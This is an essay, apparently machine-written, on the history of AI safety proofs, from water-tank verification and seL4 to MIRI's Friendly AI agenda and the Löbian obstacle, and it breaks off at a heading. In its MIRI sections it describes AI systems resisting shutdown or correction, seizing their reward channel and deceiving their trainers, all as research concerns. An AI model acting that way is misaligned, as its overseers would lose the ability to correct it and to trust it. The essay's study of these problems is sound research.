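# How AI-written safety proofs replaced the plan for human-proven Friendly AI, 2014 to 2025

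## What a safety proof is and what it depends on

Some AI safety researchers want a mathematical guarantee that an advanced AI system will do no serious harm, and in about a decade their plan for getting one changed almost completely. Around 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held that people must understand an advanced AI's design with mathematical rigour before switching it on. The aim was Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes itself. From 2022 a different plan took over among those who still wanted guarantees. In this plan, AI systems write the mathematical models and search for the proofs, while people review the assumptions and trust a small program to check the proofs. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for this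 approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Much of the safety work at the time instead consisted of fine-tuning neural networks to fit human preferences better, which they called valuable but inadequate.

### A tank with two limits

Both ideas need the same few parts, which a water tank can illustrate. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) describes a tank with a pump and a controller that switches the pump on and off. The water level rises by 1 inch per second while the pump runs and falls by 2 inches per second while it is off. The controller signals "off" when the rising level passes 10 inches and "on" when the falling level passes 5, and the pump reacts two seconds after each signal. The level starts at 1 inch with the pump running, and it must stay between 1 and 12 inches.

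The requirement that the level stay between 1 and 12 inches is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The two rates, the delay and the starting level make up the world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety proof must show that the controller meets the specification in this world model at every moment, however long the tank runs.

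One way to do it is to split the tank's cycle into four phases and make a claim about the level, *y*, in each.

| Phase | Pump | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | on | *y* is between 1 and 10 |
| "Off" signal sent *x* seconds ago | still on | *y* = 10 + *x*, with *x* at most 2 |
| Draining | off | *y* is between 5 and 12 |
| "On" signal sent *x* seconds ago | still off | *y* = 5 − 2*x*, with *x* at most 2 |

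The tank starts in the filling phase at 1 inch, so the claim for that phase is true at the start. The filling phase ends at 10 inches. Two seconds later the level is 12 and draining begins, which fits the claim for draining. Draining ends at 5 inches, two more seconds bring the level back down to 1, and the cycle repeats. In every row *y* is between 1 and 12, so the level stays within its limits.

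A person can follow that argument. A formal proof is an argument of the same kind written in a precise logical language, so that a program can check every step. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents one such language, designed for systems that mix computer decisions with physical motion. Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, use it to write safety claims in this form:

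`A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S`

The formula means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, then S holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physical plant responds. For the tank, A is the starting state, "ctrl" is the switching rule, "plant" is the behaviour of the water and the pump, and S is the pair of limits. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof of such a claim only if every step follows the rules.

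Writing the claim down this exactly helps even before anyone has proved it, because it exposes assumptions that people make without noticing. Platzer's example is the claim that a ball starting at height H stays between the ground and H. As first written, the claim is false, because the ball could start with an upward velocity. To make it true, Platzer has to add that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and how much speed the ball keeps after each bounce.

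### The modelled tank and the real one

The tank proof is correct, but it covers only the world model, which describes the tank with a handful of numbers. If the model is wrong about the pump, and the real one takes three seconds to react instead of two, the level climbs to 13 inches before the pump stops, and on the way down the tank runs dry before the pump starts.

Much smaller errors can also take the water past a limit, because the modelled level reaches both limits exactly. If the real pump raises the level by 1.1 inches per second, the water reaches 12.2 inches. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Radojicic, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) took a version of the same tank, let both rates vary by up to 0.1 inches per second, and simulated the whole range of values at once over 40 seconds. It found that these inaccuracies could lead to an error even with every sensor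 working.

Garcia and colleagues tried the method on a real water-treatment testbed, whose tanks also have an upper and a lower limit. Its engineers had set the switching levels by experience, and the control code had been accepted as safe. When Garcia and colleagues added equations for the water, the verification failed. The model did not limit the flow rates, so a fast enough inflow could overflow a tank between two sensor readings. They changed the rule so that the inlet valve closes whenever the current inflow could fill the remaining space before the next reading, corrected the pump's rule in a similar way, and proved the new version safe.

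They then compared four days of recorded plant data with the verified code. In 238 of roughly 40,000 possible time intervals, the valves and pump did not do what the verified code would have ordered. A simplified version of the plant's existing code had 439 such mismatches. Most mismatches came at start-up or close to the switching levels. They don't count against the proof, because the plant was not running the verified code. But real plants do behave in ways their models don't cover, and the proof gives no protection while that is happening.

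Any model of physics deviates from reality, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. They therefore add a monitor that checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a fallback controller when they do not. They derive the monitor from the model used in the safety proof and prove that the monitor is correct. This is only a partial remedy, because the fallback still has to work in whatever conditions triggered the monitor.

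### Finding a proof and checking one

The hard part of the tank proof was finding the four claims in the table. Checking them takes only a few additions and comparisons. The obvious claim, that the level is between 1 and 12 inches in every phase, is true but too weak for a step-by-step proof. It allows a tank at 11 inches with the pump on and no signal sent, and the level in that tank would keep rising past 12. The claims in the table work because they exclude that state. Logicians call claims like these invariants, meaning that they are true at the start and every step of the system keeps them true.

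A patient student will find the invariant for a tank, but no method is guaranteed to find one for every system. Alur and colleagues note that even for systems like the tank, where every quantity changes at a constant rate in each phase, it is undecidable whether the system can ever reach a given state. This means that no program can answer the question correctly in all cases.

Checking a proof is more mechanical than finding one. The checker compares each step with a fixed list of rules, without any guesswork. Longer proofs take longer to check, but how long a proof took to find makes no difference.

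The author of a proof therefore does not need to be trustworthy. If the rules are sound and the checker works, no proof of a false claim will pass, whoever submits it. A careless or dishonest author, or a machine that nobody understands, can still waste the recipient's time. An untrusted author could also prove an easier claim and pass it off as the one that matters, so the recipient has to keep control of the claim.

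### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system on this principle in the 1990s. Their problem came from operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full access to the machine, and other programs sometimes want to install small pieces of their own code inside it. One example is a packet filter, which looks at each incoming network packet and decides whether a program wants to receive it. Inside the kernel a filter runs fast, and a bad one can do a lot of harm. The usual protection was to check the filter's actions while it ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code instead: software delivered with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, which the recipient checks before running it. It works like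 this:

1. The recipient publishes the rule. A packet filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards in its own code (so that it must finish), and must leave certain registers alone. With the rule comes a fixed procedure that turns any program into a logical claim. If the claim is true, the program obeys the rule.
2. The author writes the program, runs the procedure to obtain the claim, and finds a proof of it by any means available. The program and the proof travel together.
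3. The recipient runs the procedure again, on the code that actually arrived, and checks that the enclosed proof is a valid proof of that claim.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs at full speed with no further supervision.

The recipient works out the claim independently, so the author cannot substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the code in transit, the claim will probably change too, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the rule, and the tampering is harmless. The recipient doesn't need digital signatures or have to judge whether the author is trustworthy.

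Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on four filters of between 8 and 47 machine instructions. Their proof-finding program, which they describe as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Finding a proof for these short programs therefore took thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula's follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, rests the whole method on the belief that checking is "much easier than proof generation". The recipient has to trust its own safety rule and the checker, but not whatever produced the proof.

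The filters were easy cases, though, because they contained no loops. For a routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand, which they saw as the main obstacle to automating the work. Their rule also required only that a filter stay within its own memory and finish, so a filter that threw away every packet would have passed.

### The price of a proof made by people

The standard example of a proof about a larger piece of software is seL4, an operating system kernel from Australia. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. It follows, among other things, that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has 200,000 lines, which people wrote by hand and a program checked.

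The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and about 9 into proof tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. As with the tank, much of the labour went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, and they took up 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. Klein and colleagues thought that a second kernel of this kind would need only about 6 person-years of proof. Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, after ordinary use had found 16.

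The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that turns C into machine code) was correct, along with the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. Some of this was a matter of time and money. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the kernel's binary code in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. The specification may still not describe what users want, and more proof does not help with that. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic could call their result a proof that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about. That seems fair for a kernel, but it is less reassuring where nobody knows how to write the specification.

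The seL4 proof took twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, a discouraging rate for anyone who hopes to prove things about advanced AI. Nearly all of that work, however, went into finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call seL4 a "gargantuan effort" and want AI to write both the code and the proofs, while people remain responsible for the specification. By May 2026 a British government-funded programme was working on the same division of labour. In *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, gives the search to AI and keeps the checker small. She expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, where the mistake in the tank example was, so people have to audit those with care.

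The seL4 team had to understand their proof in order to write it, but a kernel that receives proof-carrying code can rely on a proof that no person has read. Plans for proving AI safe differ in who writes the proof, who must understand it, what it proves, and which assumptions it rests on.

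## MIRI's plan: understand the design and prove it before launch

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and described the design of a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* the following year. By 2013, when the institute took the name MIRI, its plan had a reputation as an attempt to build "provably friendly" AI, meaning AI with a mathematical guarantee of good behaviour.

MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, explained why in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He had searched for the phrase in Yudkowsky's writing and not found it, although a reader later sent him similar ones, such as "provably correct Friendly AI" in a 2008 post. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would give people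 more confidence in it, rather than proofs about what it would do in the physical world.

The phrase also conflates three things MIRI wanted: for people to understand the AI's design well enough to know why it would work, for the AI's goals to stay the same while it rewrote itself, and for those goals to be good to begin with. MIRI's work on formal proof was mostly about keeping the goals the same. For the design, MIRI wanted a theory, which is looser than a proof, and it hoped the AI could learn good goals from people.

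### Understanding the design

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, starts from a result in the theory of computation. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program does, or even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that carries at least 30 tons, with a margin for error, without knowing how much any possible heap of steel would hold.

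Yudkowsky feared that researchers would instead build AI by piling up algorithms that worked, without anyone understanding how the whole system worked. He compared the early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. He worried about builders who felt sure that their AI would be friendly but had no detailed idea why. He thought that not knowing how to make an AI friendly did not by itself doom builders if they recognized their ignorance.

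MIRI turned this worry into a research programme in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that even extensive testing isn't enough to justify trusting a system smarter than people. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program found a circuit that used tracks on the computer's motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It could not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A smarter system would find stranger solutions, in situations that no test had covered.

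They wanted a "formal understanding" as well as tests, and they define it in two parts:

- an understanding of precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve;
- an understanding of precisely why this particular system should solve it.

Nobody could study the system itself until it existed, but in 2014 people could already work on the problem it was supposed to solve. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow from one another by necessity. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. Nobody could build that machine, since the tree is far too big. But programmers could see from the description what their shortcuts were approximating,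 which gave them a reason to trust some shortcuts over others.

General intelligence had no such description, and the agenda explains where existing attempts failed. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction describes a predictor that receives one bit at a time from an environment, considers every environment a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This predictor is outside the world it is learning about, while a real AI runs on hardware inside that world. The engineers in the tank example could describe the water with two rates and a delay because the controller was separate from the water.

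Other gaps concerned goals and choices. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by the reward it collects through its observations. An agent could score very well by seizing control of the channel that delivers the reward. Designers could instead score the state of the world, for example by measuring only how much diamond it contains, with diamond defined as an arrangement of atoms. But the AI's model of the world might be written in quantum physics, with nothing labelled "atom", and the designers would then have to specify how to identify diamonds in that model.

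Even the best available action was hard to define. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the copy will always make the same move. But an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed when comparing its own options, so both agents betray each other, although both would do better by cooperating.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that the foundations might emerge in the normal course of AI research, since theory has sometimes come before application and sometimes after. They argue that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. The chess comparison makes this approach look a little more promising than it should. Shannon could describe ideal play because chess has a complete set of rules. In 2014 it was far from obvious that acting well in the world could be described as cleanly, or that a theory of ideal agents would apply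 to whatever machines people ended up building.

### The argument from having one attempt

People usually get a complicated machine right by running it, seeing what breaks and fixing it. MIRI thought this might fail for an AI that could improve itself. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to make itself smarter would then spot further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues make it the starting point for the institute's work.

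The 2014 agenda supplies most of the remaining steps. Operators correct an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. A system smarter than its operators could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or set up other agents to act for it. It would also have a reason to, because an agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and keeps that goal. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to resist operators who tried to correct it. If it were already more capable than they were, it would probably succeed, and the mistake would be permanent.

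Critics found weak points in this argument early. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, written while MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, considers what Yudkowsky must believe to insist on a mathematically designed AI. One possibility is that he thought a very fast takeoff, soon after the first general AI, was overwhelmingly likely. If capabilities grow slowly enough for people to react, or if early systems continue to accept corrections, engineers get a second attempt and the case for finishing the theory first is much weaker.

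Soares and Fallenstein call mistakes in the initial design inevitable and devote part of MIRI's agenda to agents that would tolerate being corrected, a property called corrigibility. Their test case is to find preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a shutdown button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong had a partial solution. The obvious shortcuts did not work. For example, an agent that loses points for deception has a reason to find manipulations that fall just outside the definition of deception.

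If people could build a corrigible agent, one that accepted correction, they could fix its other flaws after launch. That is a smaller task than getting everything right beforehand, but in 2014 nobody knew how to define corrigibility formally, let alone prove that a design had it.

### Proofs written by the machine

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky answers a common objection to Friendly AI, that a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and discard the goals people had given it. He replies that being able to change its goals would not give an AI a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. An AI could still change its goals by accident while trying to make some other improvement.

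To deal with accidents, he borrowed a method from the chip industry. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove important parts of the design correct in advance. People aren't reliable enough to check billions of steps, and the theorem-proving programs of the time could not find such proofs alone, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. So a human engineer chose the next intermediate claim, a complex program generated a formal proof of it, and a simple program checked every step.

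Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might do all of these jobs when it changed its own code. It would be inventive enough to choose the intermediate claims and precise enough to verify the result. He had said something similar in a 2005 mailing list comment, which Muehlhauser quotes as the clearest account of what Yudkowsky meant by "provable". In that comment, he hoped that an AI at least as good at deductive reasoning as a human mathematician would make provably correct rewrites.

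So the plan always had the machine write the proofs about its successors. People might never read those proofs, and after enough rewrites they would have little hope of doing so. But people did have to understand and justify the first system, including its rule for accepting or rejecting changes to itself. This works like proof-carrying code, except that the same AI both writes and receives the proof.

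The reason for wanting proof at this point, and not just very careful testing, is the number of rewrites. Suppose each one carries an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals. The chance that at least one of *n* rewrites does so is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one missed error is 63 per cent after 1,000 rewrites and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. Testing a sample of cases always leaves some chance of missing an error, and that chance recurs with each rewrite. Formal proofs all depend on the same axioms and the same checker, so further rewrites add no new source of error. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's 2013 introduction to his technical work on the subject, gives this as the reason for interest in proof and dismisses absolute safety as a chimera.

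In the same post, Yudkowsky admits that formal logic is a poor fit for most of the real world, but he argues that such proofs could apply to an AI's early rewrites of itself because these would happen inside a computer chip, which behaves almost exactly as its designers specify. I think he was right about the chip, and a proof of this kind could show that the new code still uses the same standard for choosing its actions. But whether those actions turn out well depends on the AI's beliefs about everything outside the chip.

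### The Löbian obstacle

Unlike a chip designer, an AI that checks a new version of itself cannot work out what the new version would do in every situation, because if it could, the new version would not be any smarter. MIRI called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein write that existing methods might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an AI commanding a whole war would come up with plans that nobody had listed in advance. The older system therefore has to trust the newer one on general grounds. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) treats this as a question about the first agent's reasoning, since everything its successors do depends on whether it reasoned well about them.

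Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had built a small mathematical model of the problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" means that an agent builds a successor with the same essential design, which then builds another, like a pattern repeating across a floor. In a simplified version of the model, each agent takes an action only after finding a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

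Building a successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that it is safe. If the successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory, the parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent never has to predict a particular action, which is just what the Vingean principle requires. It can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 causes the trouble, because the parent accepts only proofs in T, and so T has to prove that whatever T proves is true. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the parent needs T to prove

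`□φ → φ`

for every statement φ of the form "action *b* is safe".

This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules it out. Under the theorem, if T proves `□φ → φ` for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. The argument then runs:

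1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ amounts to. T can also confirm that it proves ψ, since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together these give a proof of φ. So `□ψ → □φ`, and T can prove this.
2. By assumption, T proves `□φ → φ`. Joining the two, T proves `□ψ → φ`.
3. But `□ψ → φ` is what ψ amounts to, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can therefore prove `□ψ`, and by step 2 it proves φ.

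If φ is the statement "releasing this virus is safe" and T could prove that its own proofs of φ are trustworthy, then T would also prove φ. An agent that trusted all of its own theory's proofs in this way could prove that any action is safe. If the theory is consistent, the agent can have this trust only for actions that the theory already proves safe, so the trust doesn't help it judge a successor whose actions it cannot foresee. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

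T may still be sound, and the designers may have excellent reasons to think so, but the agent cannot establish this by the only kind of argument it accepts. The designers could write an exception into the first agent, letting it build any successor that keeps both the rule and the theory. That exception would rest on their judgement, and the agent still could not approve improvements to the theory itself.

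### A chain that runs out

A parent can trust its successor if the parent reasons in a stronger theory. Given a theory T0, the theory T1 consists of T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T2 extends T1 in the same way. A parent that uses T2 can prove that anything T1 proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T1.

| Generation | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in this series that it can approve for a successor |
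|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2 | T1 |
| 2 | T1 | T0 |
| 3 | T0 | none |

The chain ends with the third agent, which cannot approve a successor that follows the proof rule with T0 or anything stronger. This agent can still take actions it can prove safe directly and build simple machines whose behaviour it can work out.

Starting with T1000 would give 1,001 generations, but somebody would have to choose the number in advance. Each agent would also be able to prove less than the one that built it, even though the system is supposed to be improving itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which Yudkowsky posted in March 2013, describes the general problem that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

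A theorem about ideal provers can still matter in part for real machines, even though they have limited memory and don't reason by pure logic. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents would have to reason with probabilities, but report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. They also expected an AI to seek something close to formal verification for its riskiest changes, much as people do for autopilot software.

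### Partial repairs

Researchers in and around MIRI found several ways to weaken the obstacle. One of them, parametric polymorphism, adds an unspecified number to the axioms to represent the remaining steps of trust. Parent and successor share these axioms, but the parent treats the successor's number as one lower than its own. Because no axiom gives the number a value, the chain of successors has no fixed end.

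Herreshoff proposed a different construction, known as Marcello's Waterfall, in which each agent in an endless chain can trust the next. It led to a new problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a button, on any day. The agent can prove that its successor will act only in ways that get the button pressed eventually, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Every later agent can prove the same about its own successor and also waits, so nobody ever presses the button.

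*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a later post, says that parametric polymorphism and a modified waterfall avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It treats the matter as still open, but concedes that researchers had not said clearly enough what they still found unsatisfactory. One concern was whether an agent could trust its own reasoning as it would any other reliable process in the world.

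Paul Christiano approached the problem through probability. In his system, an agent assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, which it can describe to within an arbitrarily small error. Löb's theorem concerns exact proof, and the small error allows a kind of self-trust that exact logic forbids. The result was an advance in logic, but it was far from a method for approving code.

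The repair that came closest to working software used HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used it to implement a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They assumed that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. This let them construct a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself and show that whatever the logic proves is true in the model. They then extended the method to systems that replace themselves, which required an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

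Like the stronger theory in the table, the extra assumption lets the checker justify accepting proofs that don't use it. Most set theorists would probably accept large cardinals of a modest size, so this may not be much to assume, but people have to make the assumption on the AI's behalf. All of these repairs dealt with idealised agents, and none was a proof about an AI that anyone could run.

### Good goals

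An AI proven to keep its goals each time it rewrites itself would keep bad goals as reliably as good ones. Yudkowsky's draft distinguishes a technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its builders think, from a philosophical failure, in which it does but they have built the wrong thing. Tiling could help prevent only technical failures. It is also in tension with corrigibility, because an agent designed to preserve its goals must still let its operators change them when they discover that the goals are wrong.

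Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone would write down human values as a formula, even for an AI with a simple task. An AI told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because the instruction leaves out nearly everything that people take for granted. The designers would also have to build the AI to act on their intentions, because it could understand them and still not follow them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

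MIRI proposed having the AI learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats. Examples can also mislead. If the training data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest lesson may be that human-shaped objects with happy expressions are good, and the AI might build animatronic dolls. The AI would need to notice what its examples left open and ask about the differences that matter, such as whether the human-shaped things have to be human, without asking about irrelevant details, such as whether there has to be a breeze.

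That was a list of research problems and contained no theorems. Some were open questions in moral philosophy, such as what an agent should do when it is uncertain about what is right. Muehlhauser thought this would make friendliness much harder to specify than security or safety, and added that people are notoriously bad at philosophy.

### What a proof could promise

Muehlhauser took his warnings about proof from cryptography, where attackers had repeatedly broken "provably secure" systems. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a large number, though nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's stated security requirements didn't cover that attack. Other attackers have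 exploited error messages or measured how much power a computer uses while it decrypts.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a new type of digital signature, with a four-page proof of a key theorem. Two years later another team showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

Muehlhauser concluded from these cases that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the specification might leave out something that people care about and the proof might contain a mistake. A proof checker reduces the second risk but not the first. It would very likely have rejected the signature proof, which was an ordinary mathematical argument for human readers, but it would not have detected Rivest's attack or the three-second delay before the pump in the tank reacts.

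He summarized MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and warned that without a proof it definitely would not. His examples support the first claim well but do little to support the second, since they all concern proofs that promised too much, and none shows that an unproved system must fail. The second claim depends on the arguments that there would be only one attempt and that errors would accumulate over many rewrites. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that since Yudkowsky held that a reasoner should assign probabilities even to mathematical claims, he should treat a proof of friendliness as something that might be wrong, and compare it with less rigorous safety measures on that basis.

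MIRI also aimed to prove less than its reputation suggested. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI, or think they would need to. He suggested that early systems might have several layers, with only the top layer of control designed for formal proof. The layers below could be too complicated to prove anything about, as long as the top layer controlled them.

Soares and Fallenstein write that people could delegate some of the work of designing safer systems to early smarter-than-human ones, if they could sufficiently trust those systems' research. Steve Omohundro had his own staged plan in 2013, in which limited, provably safe systems would help to build more powerful ones. For MIRI, the urgent research was what people had to understand before they could build a first, minimal system that deserved such trust. MIRI worked on that foundation for several more years before it changed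 course.

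## How MIRI moved away from its plan, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 five MIRI researchers answered part of a question the plan depended on, which was how a reasoner should treat mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. An agent that acts only on proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to trust a successor, and an agent that works with probabilities might avoid it. But standard probability theory is made for uncertain facts about the world, such as the result of a coin toss, and it breaks down for mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it, so a perfect probabilistic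 reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Every day a slow process of deduction produces more theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

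Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents as *n* increased. A trader could buy a share, wait for someone to calculate the digit, and then buy another. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would make 5 cents a share on average, without end. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, which is the right price for anyone who can't quickly predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same rule and give an algorithm that satisfies it.

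Some of these properties concern self-trust. If a theory T is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows,

`P_n("no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from T") → 1`

as the number of days *n* increases. The reasoner comes to trust T for proofs of any given length without first proving T consistent, much as mathematicians trust arithmetic because it has never let them down. It can learn to trust a stronger theory in the same way. It never becomes certain that T is free of contradictions altogether, and its probability for that general claim stays strictly between 0 and 1. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

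These guarantees are not enough for an AI deciding whether to hand over to a successor. They hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they don't ensure that the AI's probabilities are reliable when it decides. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and it does not choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and they leave the details of self-trust for another paper. They hoped that logical induction, like Solomonoff's predictor before it, would be a useful ideal for designers of practical systems to approximate.

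MIRI's staff had expected little progress that year on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor, and a good deal on teaching an AI good goals and making it tolerate mistakes in them. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) reports that they instead made a good deal of progress on Vingean reflection, the work closest to formal proof, and little on the other two.

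### Nobody designs a trained network line by line

Meanwhile other researchers were making rapid progress with deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network instead of programming its behaviour. They choose the network's general layout, which determines how it calculates an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers. They also choose a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each output is. Then they write a training program that repeatedly calculates which small change to each number would lower this score and makes those changes, a process called gradient descent. Nobody chooses the final numbers, which determine what the network does.

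Trained networks were a serious problem for MIRI's plan, which began with understanding the design. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted to know precisely why a particular system should solve its problem. A chip designer can explain this for a chip, because each circuit has a job and the proof can follow the design, but a trained network doesn't come with such an explanation.

A neural network is still a precise mathematical object. Anyone with a copy can follow every step of its arithmetic, and could in principle prove that certain inputs never lead to certain outputs. But many of the most important safety claims are about what the network is trying to do. To prove that a network is not planning to deceive its operators, someone would first have to define "planning to deceive" in terms of billions of numbers.

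Yudkowsky makes a related point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he first published in 2022. Developers can score a network's outward behaviour, but they have no general method for giving it a particular inner property or verifying that it has that property. A system that behaves well in training might have good goals, or it might have bad goals and be deliberately fooling its trainers. Even when developers know the loss function, a system trained to score well on it may pursue something else in new circumstances. Looking inside the network didn't yet help much, since researchers could draw graphs of its "giant inscrutable matrices" without learning whether it was planning to kill them.

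This opacity may not be permanent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to reason about networks from their internal structure, without assuming that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. It has worked on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest networks, and lists transformers, the type behind modern language models, as a possible next step. This work is far from a proof about a large model's goals, but it shows that people can try to gain some understanding of a network after training, even if nobody had it beforehand.

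### Three years of looking for new foundations

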